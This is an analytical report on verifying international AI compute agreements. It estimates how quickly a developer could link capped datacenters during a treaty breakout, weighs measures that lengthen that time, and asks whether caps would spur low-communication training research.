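Arms control treaties have used monitoring at site boundaries. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, under which inspectors could weigh and scan vehicles leaving former missile factories but could not enter the vehicles or the factories. They think similar monitoring at a datacenter could give some clues from its power use, heat and network bandwidth. Their draft treaty also allows limits on the bandwidth between chips and the datacenter's network. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates the monitoring of goods at datacenter gates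 as highly feasible within two years. It calls joint monitoring of network traffic desirable but does not assess it.

Both this scheme and the hashing gateway described in the previous section depend on knowing every connection. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the gateway, assumes that physical monitoring prevents traffic from going around it and does not try to solve that problem. In the research note, nacicankaya expects only a few fiber connections to leave a typical building, which makes the assumption reasonable for a site that serves chatbots. It is much harder to accept for a building connected to 200,000 fibers. A regulator could require new sites to bring all outside cables through one or two rooms, but changing an existing campus would be expensive.

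Links also involve companies and countries outside the agreement. A carrier may own the fiber and the amplifier huts and have other customers on the same route. The far end may be an ordinary network hub that passes the data on to another site. Metering all the traffic that leaves each AI site would avoid the need to inspect the carrier's property or follow the data beyond the hub. But the meters would also count the site's commercial traffic, and the owner might not want a rival government to know how much there is.

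Counting hardware becomes less useful as the cap gets lower. A single 800 Gbps plug can carry 80 times a 10 Gbps cap, so a regulator would have to ban fast plugs on outside links or rely entirely on traffic meters. Undeclared sites are outside the scheme, and they are the most likely to use connections of a few gigabits per second.

Sealed fibers and empty ports also remain in place. A seal can show that someone has connected more capacity than the cap allows, but it cannot stop them from using the extra capacity.

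## How fast could capped sites be linked in a breakout?

In a breakout, a party drops an agreement and tries to finish a forbidden run before others can respond. For a developer with several capped sites,

breakout time = time to connect the sites + time to get a joint run working + time to train.

The last part is the easiest to estimate. Once linked, the ten sites in the earlier example, with 100,000 H100-equivalents each, would take about 19 days to complete a training run the size of Grok 4's. The first part can take from a day to two years, depending on what already connects the sites.

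In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of MIRI define breakout time as the time an actor would need to carry out prohibited AI activities. Their open research questions include estimating breakout time for secret datacenters and secret chip production. Nobody appears to have published an estimate for linking capped sites, so the totals below are rough calculations from commercial lead times and a few guesses.

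### Links that are lit but restricted

If the agreement limits traffic only through router settings, the developer can lift the limit in minutes and test the links within days. A commercial service gives an upper bound on the time needed. The fiber company Uniti planned to install terminals in advance on 40 routes so that it could deliver a new 100 or 400 Gbps wavelength in under three weeks, according to Rallies' *Uniti Wholesale Launches FastWaves to Deliver 100G/400G in Under Three Weeks*. That time includes processing a customer's order, which a developer with its own equipment could skip.

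Limiting the hardware instead of the settings would add little time. Under a cap of 10 Tbps, each site could keep 12 plugs of 800 Gbps. A fiber pair and its amplifiers can normally carry 64 wavelengths, so the developer could fill one pair to each of a site's two neighbors by adding 116 plugs per site. At the $10,000 per plug assumed earlier, the 1,160 plugs for all ten sites would cost about $12 million, and a small crew could insert them in a day or two.

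Each site could then send about 100 Tbps, a twentieth of what the full 1.1 Pbps links would carry, and the run would still take only 19 to 38 days. A developer in a hurry therefore needs far less equipment than one building a permanent network. If low-communication training worked at this scale, the developer would need no new equipment, because 10 Tbps would already be enough.

### Dark fiber without terminals

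If dark fiber runs between the sites, the developer has to lease it, install plugs and terminals at the sites, and put amplifiers in about 20 huts along the ring. Jones, who sells fiber networks for the US company Lightpath, writes in *Your AI Campus Has a Power Date. It Needs a Network Date* that a datacenter developer in a well-connected city used to be able to call a carrier 90 days before opening and have service in time.

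The fiber lease itself would hardly stand out. The full ring in the example needs 42 fibers on each link, and the minimal version needs two. Fierce Network's *Zayo product chief* reports that Zayo's average long-haul order used to be 8 to 12 fibers and that customers then began asking for 144 to 432.

Getting the equipment could take much longer. Jones cites lead times of more than 60 weeks for optical equipment from preferred manufacturers. The market research firm Dell'Oro found that demand in the third quarter of 2026 far exceeded supply, and IEEE ComSoc's *Optical Transport Market +24% in Q3 2026 due to Hyperscaler Cloud Demand* reports that major vendors were quoting delivery dates into 2028.

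This shortage would slow a newcomer more than a large cloud company. IEEE ComSoc notes that the largest cloud providers can secure supplies years ahead. They can also take plugs from other links. The minimal ten-site ring needs only about 1,280 plugs in total, while Meta's planned connection between two regions needs at least 20,000 at each end. So the 60-week delay is realistic only if inspectors count the equipment across the whole company or country, including spares.

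### No fiber at all

Jones says permits, ground conditions and lead times can stretch a new network build to two years, with cable alone taking up to 60 weeks to arrive. Two years is his upper figure, and he has a commercial interest in persuading customers to start early. A government breaking out could also waive permits and use many crews at once.

The amount of fiber needed would not limit how fast the sites could be linked. The ten-site ring is about 1,300 miles long and needs 42 fibers along its whole length, or about 55,000 fiber miles. That is less than half of the 120,000 fiber miles that Microsoft says it added in one year. But Microsoft's figure doesn't include how many miles of trench it dug or how long any one route took.

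Route miles are a better comparison. Zayo expected to complete eight long-haul projects totaling 2,951 route miles in 2023, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Zayo announces “Waves on Demand,” security enhancements, and network growth*. The ring would be less than half of what this one builder planned for a year. Zayo now reports that it is building more than 15,000 route miles, some of which add fiber to existing corridors. Much of this will run between places where AI sites are being built, so over time fewer pairs of sites will lack fiber between them.

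A developer could also lay empty conduits and unused fiber before the breakout. A cap on data rates doesn't forbid either, so the developer could do so openly and describe both as spare capacity. To keep sites in this starting condition, an agreement would have to restrict construction as well as traffic.

### Getting the joint run to work

No developer appears to have published how long it took to get its first multi-site run working. The work includes tuning data transfers for the distance between sites, choosing how to divide the model and finding faulty connections. Google and Meta have already done this for models they released, so their engineers would not have to learn it during a breakout. Other developers can also get software that combines gradients within each site before combining them across sites.

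A team could legally rehearse most of the work of linking sites. A capped developer could imitate long links inside one site, using spools of fiber like those on Li and colleagues' test bed, and have its software tested before the breakout. The estimates below allow one week for a team that has rehearsed. A team that hasn't might need two months more, though both numbers are guesses.

The developer could also start with a partly trained model. If the agreement allows runs of up to 10^26 operations, one site could legally do that much in about 39 days. The ten linked sites would then finish the remaining 4 × 10^26 operations in about 15 days, instead of 19 for the full run. A single site suits the early part of a run, when Zhou and colleagues found that smaller batches work best.

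### Weeks, or years

The table shows the sum of the three parts for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations, assuming the team has rehearsed. The training times are based on links of only 100 Tbps per site.

| Links when the breakout starts | Connecting | Getting the run to work | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lit, restricted by settings or missing plugs | 1 day to 3 weeks | 1 week | 19–38 days | 4 to 9 weeks |
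| Dark fiber, equipment in stock | 2 to 13 weeks | 1 week | 19–38 days | 6 to 19 weeks |
| Dark fiber, equipment on order | 60 weeks or more | 1 week | 19–38 days | 15 months or more |
| No fiber | Up to 2 years | 1 week | 19–38 days | Up to about 25 months |
| One site working alone | None | None | 117–195 days | 4 to 6 months |

The two weeks for installing equipment from stock is another guess, and the 13 weeks is Jones's old 90-day norm.

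The total ranges from weeks to years, depending on the state of the links. But a developer who would need 15 months to link its sites would instead train the model at one of them in four to six months (last row), so removing the links can't make this breakout take longer than that.

The links matter more when one site can't finish the run in a reasonable time. A run ten times larger, 5 × 10^27 operations, would take one site three to five years. Ten linked sites would need about six months, so the breakout would take about seven months if fast links were already running and up to two and a half years if there were no fiber. Lowering the site cap has the same effect. With a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents, one site would need about five years for the original run. A cap on links therefore adds time to a breakout only if the site cap is low compared with the run it is meant to prevent.

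### Could others respond in time?

The most developed model of this race is in Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, which studies a pause in frontier AI development agreed by two countries. One country is six months behind and secretly resumes development while the leader stays paused. If the pause doesn't expire first, the leader keeps its lead only if

detection delay + time to restart < time the follower needs to catch up.

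Gan finds that a follower that cheats at the start of the pause would catch up with the leader in 12 months. This falls to 8.6 months if it cheats after a year and 5.7 months after two years, because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A response plan that was good enough at the start can therefore fail later. If the follower cheats after a year and the leader takes ten months to notice, the follower will already have overtaken it.

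Under Gan's assumptions, both countries would pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating only while the catch-up time is at least 6.9 months. Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and it depends on assumed values for survival, control of AI and the cost of monitoring. The threshold also refers to the time a follower takes to catch up, which is different from the time needed to finish one training run. Still, different assumptions would have to lower the threshold a great deal to make a breakout of four to nine weeks over lit links safe.

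Inspectors would probably notice a change in equipment quickly. If they visited each of the ten sites at random about once a month, they would be at one of them every three days on average, and finding 116 extra plugs at one site would be enough to reveal the breakout. But if the developer had only changed settings, a visit might show nothing, and inspectors would need meters on the links, which could report the change within hours.

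Most responses to a breakout take longer than noticing it. Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy, economic sanctions and visa bans, and allow states to escalate to disrupting the project. Sanctions are unlikely to stop a run that ends in a month. A government can cut a company's power the same day if the company breaks out against its wishes, but nobody inside the country will do that if the government itself is breaking out.

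*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists unplugging chips or whole datacenters as an emergency measure that others could verify from power draw, cameras or visits. The measure requires the operator's cooperation, so it is more useful for helping a state disprove a false alarm than for stopping one that is really breaking out.

A notice period helps only with a party that leaves openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement obtains chips and starts building a datacenter. The fastest large AI datacenter so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one-gigawatt datacenter would take 12. A country with ten capped sites and active links between them would have nothing to build, so it could be training within weeks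 of breaking the agreement. If it gave notice, it could also use the four months to prepare.

A rival might respond by linking its own sites. If both sides have lit links, the rival could finish a few days after the cheater, which leaves little reason to cheat. If both have removed their terminals but one has secretly kept a stock, the other might wait more than a year for equipment. Measures that slow a breakout can therefore slow the response too, and they are safer when inspectors can count the stocks on both sides.

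### Measures that lengthen the clock

Removing terminals and spare plugs is the most useful measure aimed at the links. It moves a developer from the first row of the table to the second if the equipment is in a warehouse, and to the third if the equipment is gone and new orders are slow. The current shortage of optical equipment adds to the delay, but manufacturers are expanding, so an agreement can't rely on a 60-week wait lasting.

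Sealing unused ports and fibers adds almost no time, but it can alert inspectors at the start of a breakout instead of halfway through.

A minimum distance between sites would barely slow training, but it would raise the cost of building the network from scratch. If neighboring sites had to be 1,000 km apart instead of 210, the ring would need about five times as much trench. It would also need roughly 130 amplifier huts instead of 20, judging by the 13 on Zayo's route from Oregon to Nevada. Where dark fiber already exists, the rule would add only the work on the huts, so it would have to come with limits on the equipment inside them.

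Sites could also be spread across different countries. A state can easily link only the sites on its own territory, and a host could cut the power or fiber to the others. If a state controlled only two of the ten sites, the joint run would take about 97 days, not much less than the 117 that one site would need with smaller batches. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, applies a similar idea to whole datacenters. According to Antoine Buteau's *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, it would place them so that a state that defected could not gain a decisive advantage in computing, and so that others could disable or destroy them if the deal collapsed. But governments would have to put strategic assets within a rival's reach. A host could also seize foreign chips on its territory, so no country could be allowed to host too many.

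A cap on total chips lengthens training no matter how well the sites are linked. With 250,000 H100-equivalents instead of a million, the run would take at least 77 days. The cap would also stop computing power from growing during the pause, which is what shrinks the window in Gan's model. Scher and colleagues write that if countries decommissioned their existing chips and the supply chain that makes them, a state might need "a decade or more" to build what it needed for superintelligence. They chose to leave the chips in use, under monitoring, because AI services are valuable, and they accept that this shortens the breakout time.

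Better algorithms would shorten a breakout even with a fixed number of chips. If the number of operations needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, then after two years a model as capable as the one in the example would need a ninth as many operations. One capped site could then train it in about three weeks, without links to other sites.

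## Would per-site caps speed up low-communication research?

A per-site cap makes developers spread their chips over more sites, and a link cap makes it hard for those sites to work together. Both make training methods that need less communication more valuable. If researchers respond by improving these methods faster than they otherwise would, the caps weaken their own effect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Barnett and Scher, mentions a similar worry about US export controls, listing "constraints breeding creativity" as a possible side effect that researchers should examine.

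### How much extra reward would a cap create?

In the ten-site example with no limit on links, the fast links cost about $400 million out of roughly $30 billion. A low-communication method would save the developer at most that $400 million and the trouble of laying fiber, which is a small gain for risking the quality of an expensive model.

A link cap of 10 Tbps would make a working low-communication method much more valuable, because the cap would remove almost all the benefit of linking the sites for synchronous training. Nine of the ten sites, worth about $27 billion, would add almost nothing to the run unless such a method worked at this scale. The developer could still use the nine sites to serve customers, so it wouldn't lose their full value, but the method could easily be worth billions of dollars.

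Even without a cap, developers have reasons to want low-communication methods, such as tolerating hardware failures. In Google's simulation, Decoupled DiLoCo spent 88% of its time on useful work, against 58% for synchronous training. If that is right, a developer training synchronously would need about 50% more chips to do the same work, which would add about $15 billion to the cost of a $30 billion cluster. The advantage today is probably much smaller, judging by the synchronous Gemini 2.5 run, which lost little time to failures. It should grow with cluster size, since more chips mean more failures.

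### The H800 and DeepSeek

The closest precedent for a link cap is a US export rule from October 2022, which restricted sales to China of chips that combined high computing power with fast links to other chips. The link threshold was 600 GB per second, according to eeNews Europe. The government chose link speed because chips with fast links are especially suited to large clusters, according to Fortune (2023).

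Nvidia responded by selling versions of its best chips with slower links between chips. South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800* reports that Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were using the H800, the Chinese version of the H100. The United States tightened its rules in October 2023 and again in December 2024 to close loopholes, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

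DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company designed the model around the chip. The H800's NVLink connections, which link the eight chips in a server, ran at 400 GB per second, compared with 900 for the H100. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) presents the result as an example of using innovation to counter restrictions. But most of DeepSeek's techniques would also have been useful on unrestricted chips, as the table shows.

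| DeepSeek's choice | Effect on communication | Useful without the export rule? |
|---|---|---|
| No tensor parallelism in training | Avoids the traffic that depends most on NVLink | Less so, because the H100's NVLink is more than twice as fast |
| Each token may use experts (sub-networks) on at most 4 servers | Data crosses the network once per server, then spreads over NVLink | Yes, since the network between servers is the slower link on both chips |
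| DualPipe, a new pipeline schedule | Sends data while the chips compute | Yes, it also reduces idle time when traffic is light |
| 8-bit numbers for data going to the experts | Halves that traffic | Yes, on any network |

Only the first row looks like a direct response to the slower NVLink. Zhao and colleagues say that DeepSeek gave each server eight 400 Gbps network cards to compensate, but that is one card per chip, which gives each chip the same network speed as in Meta's H100 clusters.

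According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), spreading the model's experts over several servers caused the heavy traffic that DualPipe overlaps with computation. That traffic mainly uses the network between servers, which the export rule did not slow. A developer who only wanted to save bandwidth would probably not have spread the experts this way. DeepSeek accepted the extra traffic because a mixture-of-experts model saves a great deal of computing, then worked to keep that traffic from slowing training.

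DeepSeek had already tested this type of model in DeepSeek-V2, but V2 also appeared after 2022, so it doesn't show what would have happened without the rule. Shortages may have pushed DeepSeek to save computing in general. Zhao and colleagues say the network design could support 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the cluster to just over 2,000.

A link cap would also cut bandwidth much more than the export rule did. The H100's NVLink was 2.25 times as fast as the H800's, while a cap of 10 Tbps would cut the outside links in the ten-site example by a factor of about 200. DeepSeek still combined gradients at every step, so its success is poor evidence about methods that let replicas train separately.

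Evidence on the wider effects of export controls is also mixed. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, found that Chinese research shifted toward efficiency after the 2022 controls, including compressing models, running them with less computation and fine-tuning only a few of their parameters. These methods help developers use models with fewer chips, which is a different problem from training large models across slow links.

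### Who works on these methods now?

Research on low-communication training was growing before the export controls and without any site caps. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) traces the idea behind DiLoCo to work from 2018. The survey covers more than 100 papers and is the source of the 20-fold yearly growth mentioned earlier. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for 2026, but that year's results include Covenant-72B and Google's Decoupled DiLoCo.

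Small companies such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research, Pluralis Research and Covenant AI build networks that pool chips over the internet. Google DeepMind and Meta also publish a lot of research on the subject. Epoch AI lists reusing old hardware and tolerating failures among their motives. None of these companies appears to publish what it spends on this work.

Douillard adds that Google wants to use idle chips wherever they are and to combine different generations of chips in one run, because new chips don't reach every datacenter at the same time. Power shortages are another motive, since frontier training may need five gigawatts by 2030, according to predictions that Transformer cited in 2025.

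Epoch AI thinks the small networks lack chips more than methods. It estimates that they could grow 30-fold to 3,000-fold, based on the largest volunteer computing project and on Bitcoin, whose hardware it values at about $30 billion. Better methods would help them only if they could also attract enough hardware to grow that much.

Large developers have plenty of chips but, without a cap, little need for low-communication training. None has published a test of it at the scale of a frontier model.

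A link cap would give developers a reason to run that test. If the ten-site cluster lasts four years, using all of it for the 19 days of a full run costs about $400 million, and developers would run a smaller trial first. A developer that could not otherwise train on all ten sites together would probably find this cheap. A link cap might therefore mainly bring forward a few large experiments, which could take months rather than the years new methods usually need.

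### Could a cap slow the research instead?

A cap could also reduce the money and hardware available for research. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimates how much computing went into developing 36 improvements used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with no more than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that strong caps could shift research toward techniques that need less computing.

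The estimate covers only the experiments in the original papers, not failed attempts or most later tests at larger scale, which can take far more computing. Some techniques also need many chips even though they use few operations. ZeRO, which divides a model's training data structures among chips to save memory, took almost no computing to develop but needed hardware equal to about 50 H100s. Methods for training across sites are likely to need many chips too, because researchers need several replicas to test them. Barnett did not study these methods and suggests them for future work.

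The amount of hardware used to develop new techniques has also roughly doubled every year. If that continues, the median would reach about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap of 100,000 H100s per site would hardly affect such experiments, but a cap of 16 would rule out many of them unless researchers could work in monitored facilities.

A cap's effect on investment depends on which developers it covers. DeepSeek was competing with US companies that had better chips, so it had a strong reason to catch up. A cap on one country's developers would put them in a similar position. Under a worldwide agreement that also limited the size of training runs, developers would have no larger rival to catch, and investors would have less reason to pay for methods that make larger runs possible. Nobody appears to have estimated how much spending would fall.

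### Restricting the research itself

MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, would restrict "distributed or decentralized training methods" that could enable the development of superintelligence outside monitored facilities, rather than rely on weaker incentives to develop them. It would also restrict methods designed to evade the treaty's limits on training. Scher and colleagues argue that dangerous training is much harder to prevent when developers can use many small, scattered clusters.

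An international body would sort restricted research into two classes, controlled and banned. Researchers could continue controlled research under monitoring, but governments would have to prohibit banned research, along with publishing, funding and teaching it. Each country would need an agency to stay in touch with researchers in nearby fields and punish violations. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in organizations with a high risk of violations. Inspectors would also check that developers used only approved methods in the medium-sized runs that the treaty allows with approval.

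Scher and colleagues think this is feasible partly because few people work at the frontier. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress. They also point to US precedents. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made some nuclear information secret as soon as it was created, and export rules restricted cryptography until 1996.

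Both precedents also show the difficulties. The government gave up most of its controls on cryptography, and strong encryption is now in ordinary phones. The US Supreme Court has never decided whether the rule on nuclear information violates freedom of speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979.

A ban on this research would come too late to keep the basic methods secret. DiLoCo's outer update takes two lines of algebra, and researchers have published it many times. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few researchers with common hardware could do some forbidden work unnoticed, although their example is research into different kinds of AI. A large test would be much harder to hide because it needs many chips at several sites. The main gap in the evidence is also the lack of large tests, so a ban could be most effective against the research that matters most.

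The harder objection is that low-communication methods also have peaceful uses. A method that keeps a run going when chips fail also lets capped sites train together, so a regulator can't tell the two uses apart by looking at the algorithm. Universities could use such a method to combine their supercomputers. Hospitals use closely related methods to train a shared model without pooling patients' records.

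The draft treaty exempts research on specific applications such as medical diagnosis, so the hospitals would probably be exempt. Google's work on training general models would be a borderline case. The international body could classify it as controlled and allow it only in monitored datacenters, which would preserve most of the research's benefits but make it slower and less open.

### Caused by the cap, or coming anyway?

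Research in this area was already growing quickly, so faster progress after a cap would not prove that the cap caused it. The best evidence would come from comparing developers under a cap with those outside it, before and after it took effect. Jin and colleagues made this kind of comparison for open language-model software. Around major US policy events, developers' copies of each project rose by 0.143 a week for projects linked to China and by 0.012 for those linked to the United States. Jin and colleagues treat this as an association rather than proof of cause. A worldwide cap would leave no developers outside it to compare with.

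The design of new methods could also hint at whether a cap is driving the research. If developers started exchanging results just rarely enough to fit a 10 Tbps cap, or made replicas exactly as large as a permitted site, they would be responding to the cap. If Google used Decoupled DiLoCo for a frontier model while it could still build fast links, the method would have come without a cap. Regulators would also need to record the size and quality of the largest runs before a cap began, because too few runs have been published to show a reliable trend.

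How much the cause matters depends on the height of the cap and on whether it includes the links.

**A high site cap with free links.** The fast links are so cheap that it hardly matters whether the cap speeds up the alternatives.

Induced research matters most under a high site cap with a link cap, because the link cap works only while low-communication training fails at large scale. If a successful test would have come in year five without the cap but comes in year one with it, the regulator loses four years of protection. These dates are only illustrative, but a regulator should not count on a link cap working for long without limits on total chips or on training.

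Faster research would have a limited benefit under a very low site cap. Epoch AI estimates that eight replicas need 1.5 times as much computing as one to reach the same quality, compared with the 1.25 times estimated earlier for a 2.4-billion-parameter model. If the trend holds up to 10,000 replicas, they would need six times as much. A perfect method would therefore cut the chips needed to a sixth. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, ordinary progress would achieve the same reduction in about 20 months.

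Existing methods are already a problem for the lowest caps. Covenant-72B's run was about half the size that MIRI's draft treaty would ban and 48 times the size that would require approval. The smallest participants had roughly 18 to 20 H100-equivalents each, so they would need only slightly smaller clusters to stay under the treaty's limit of 16.
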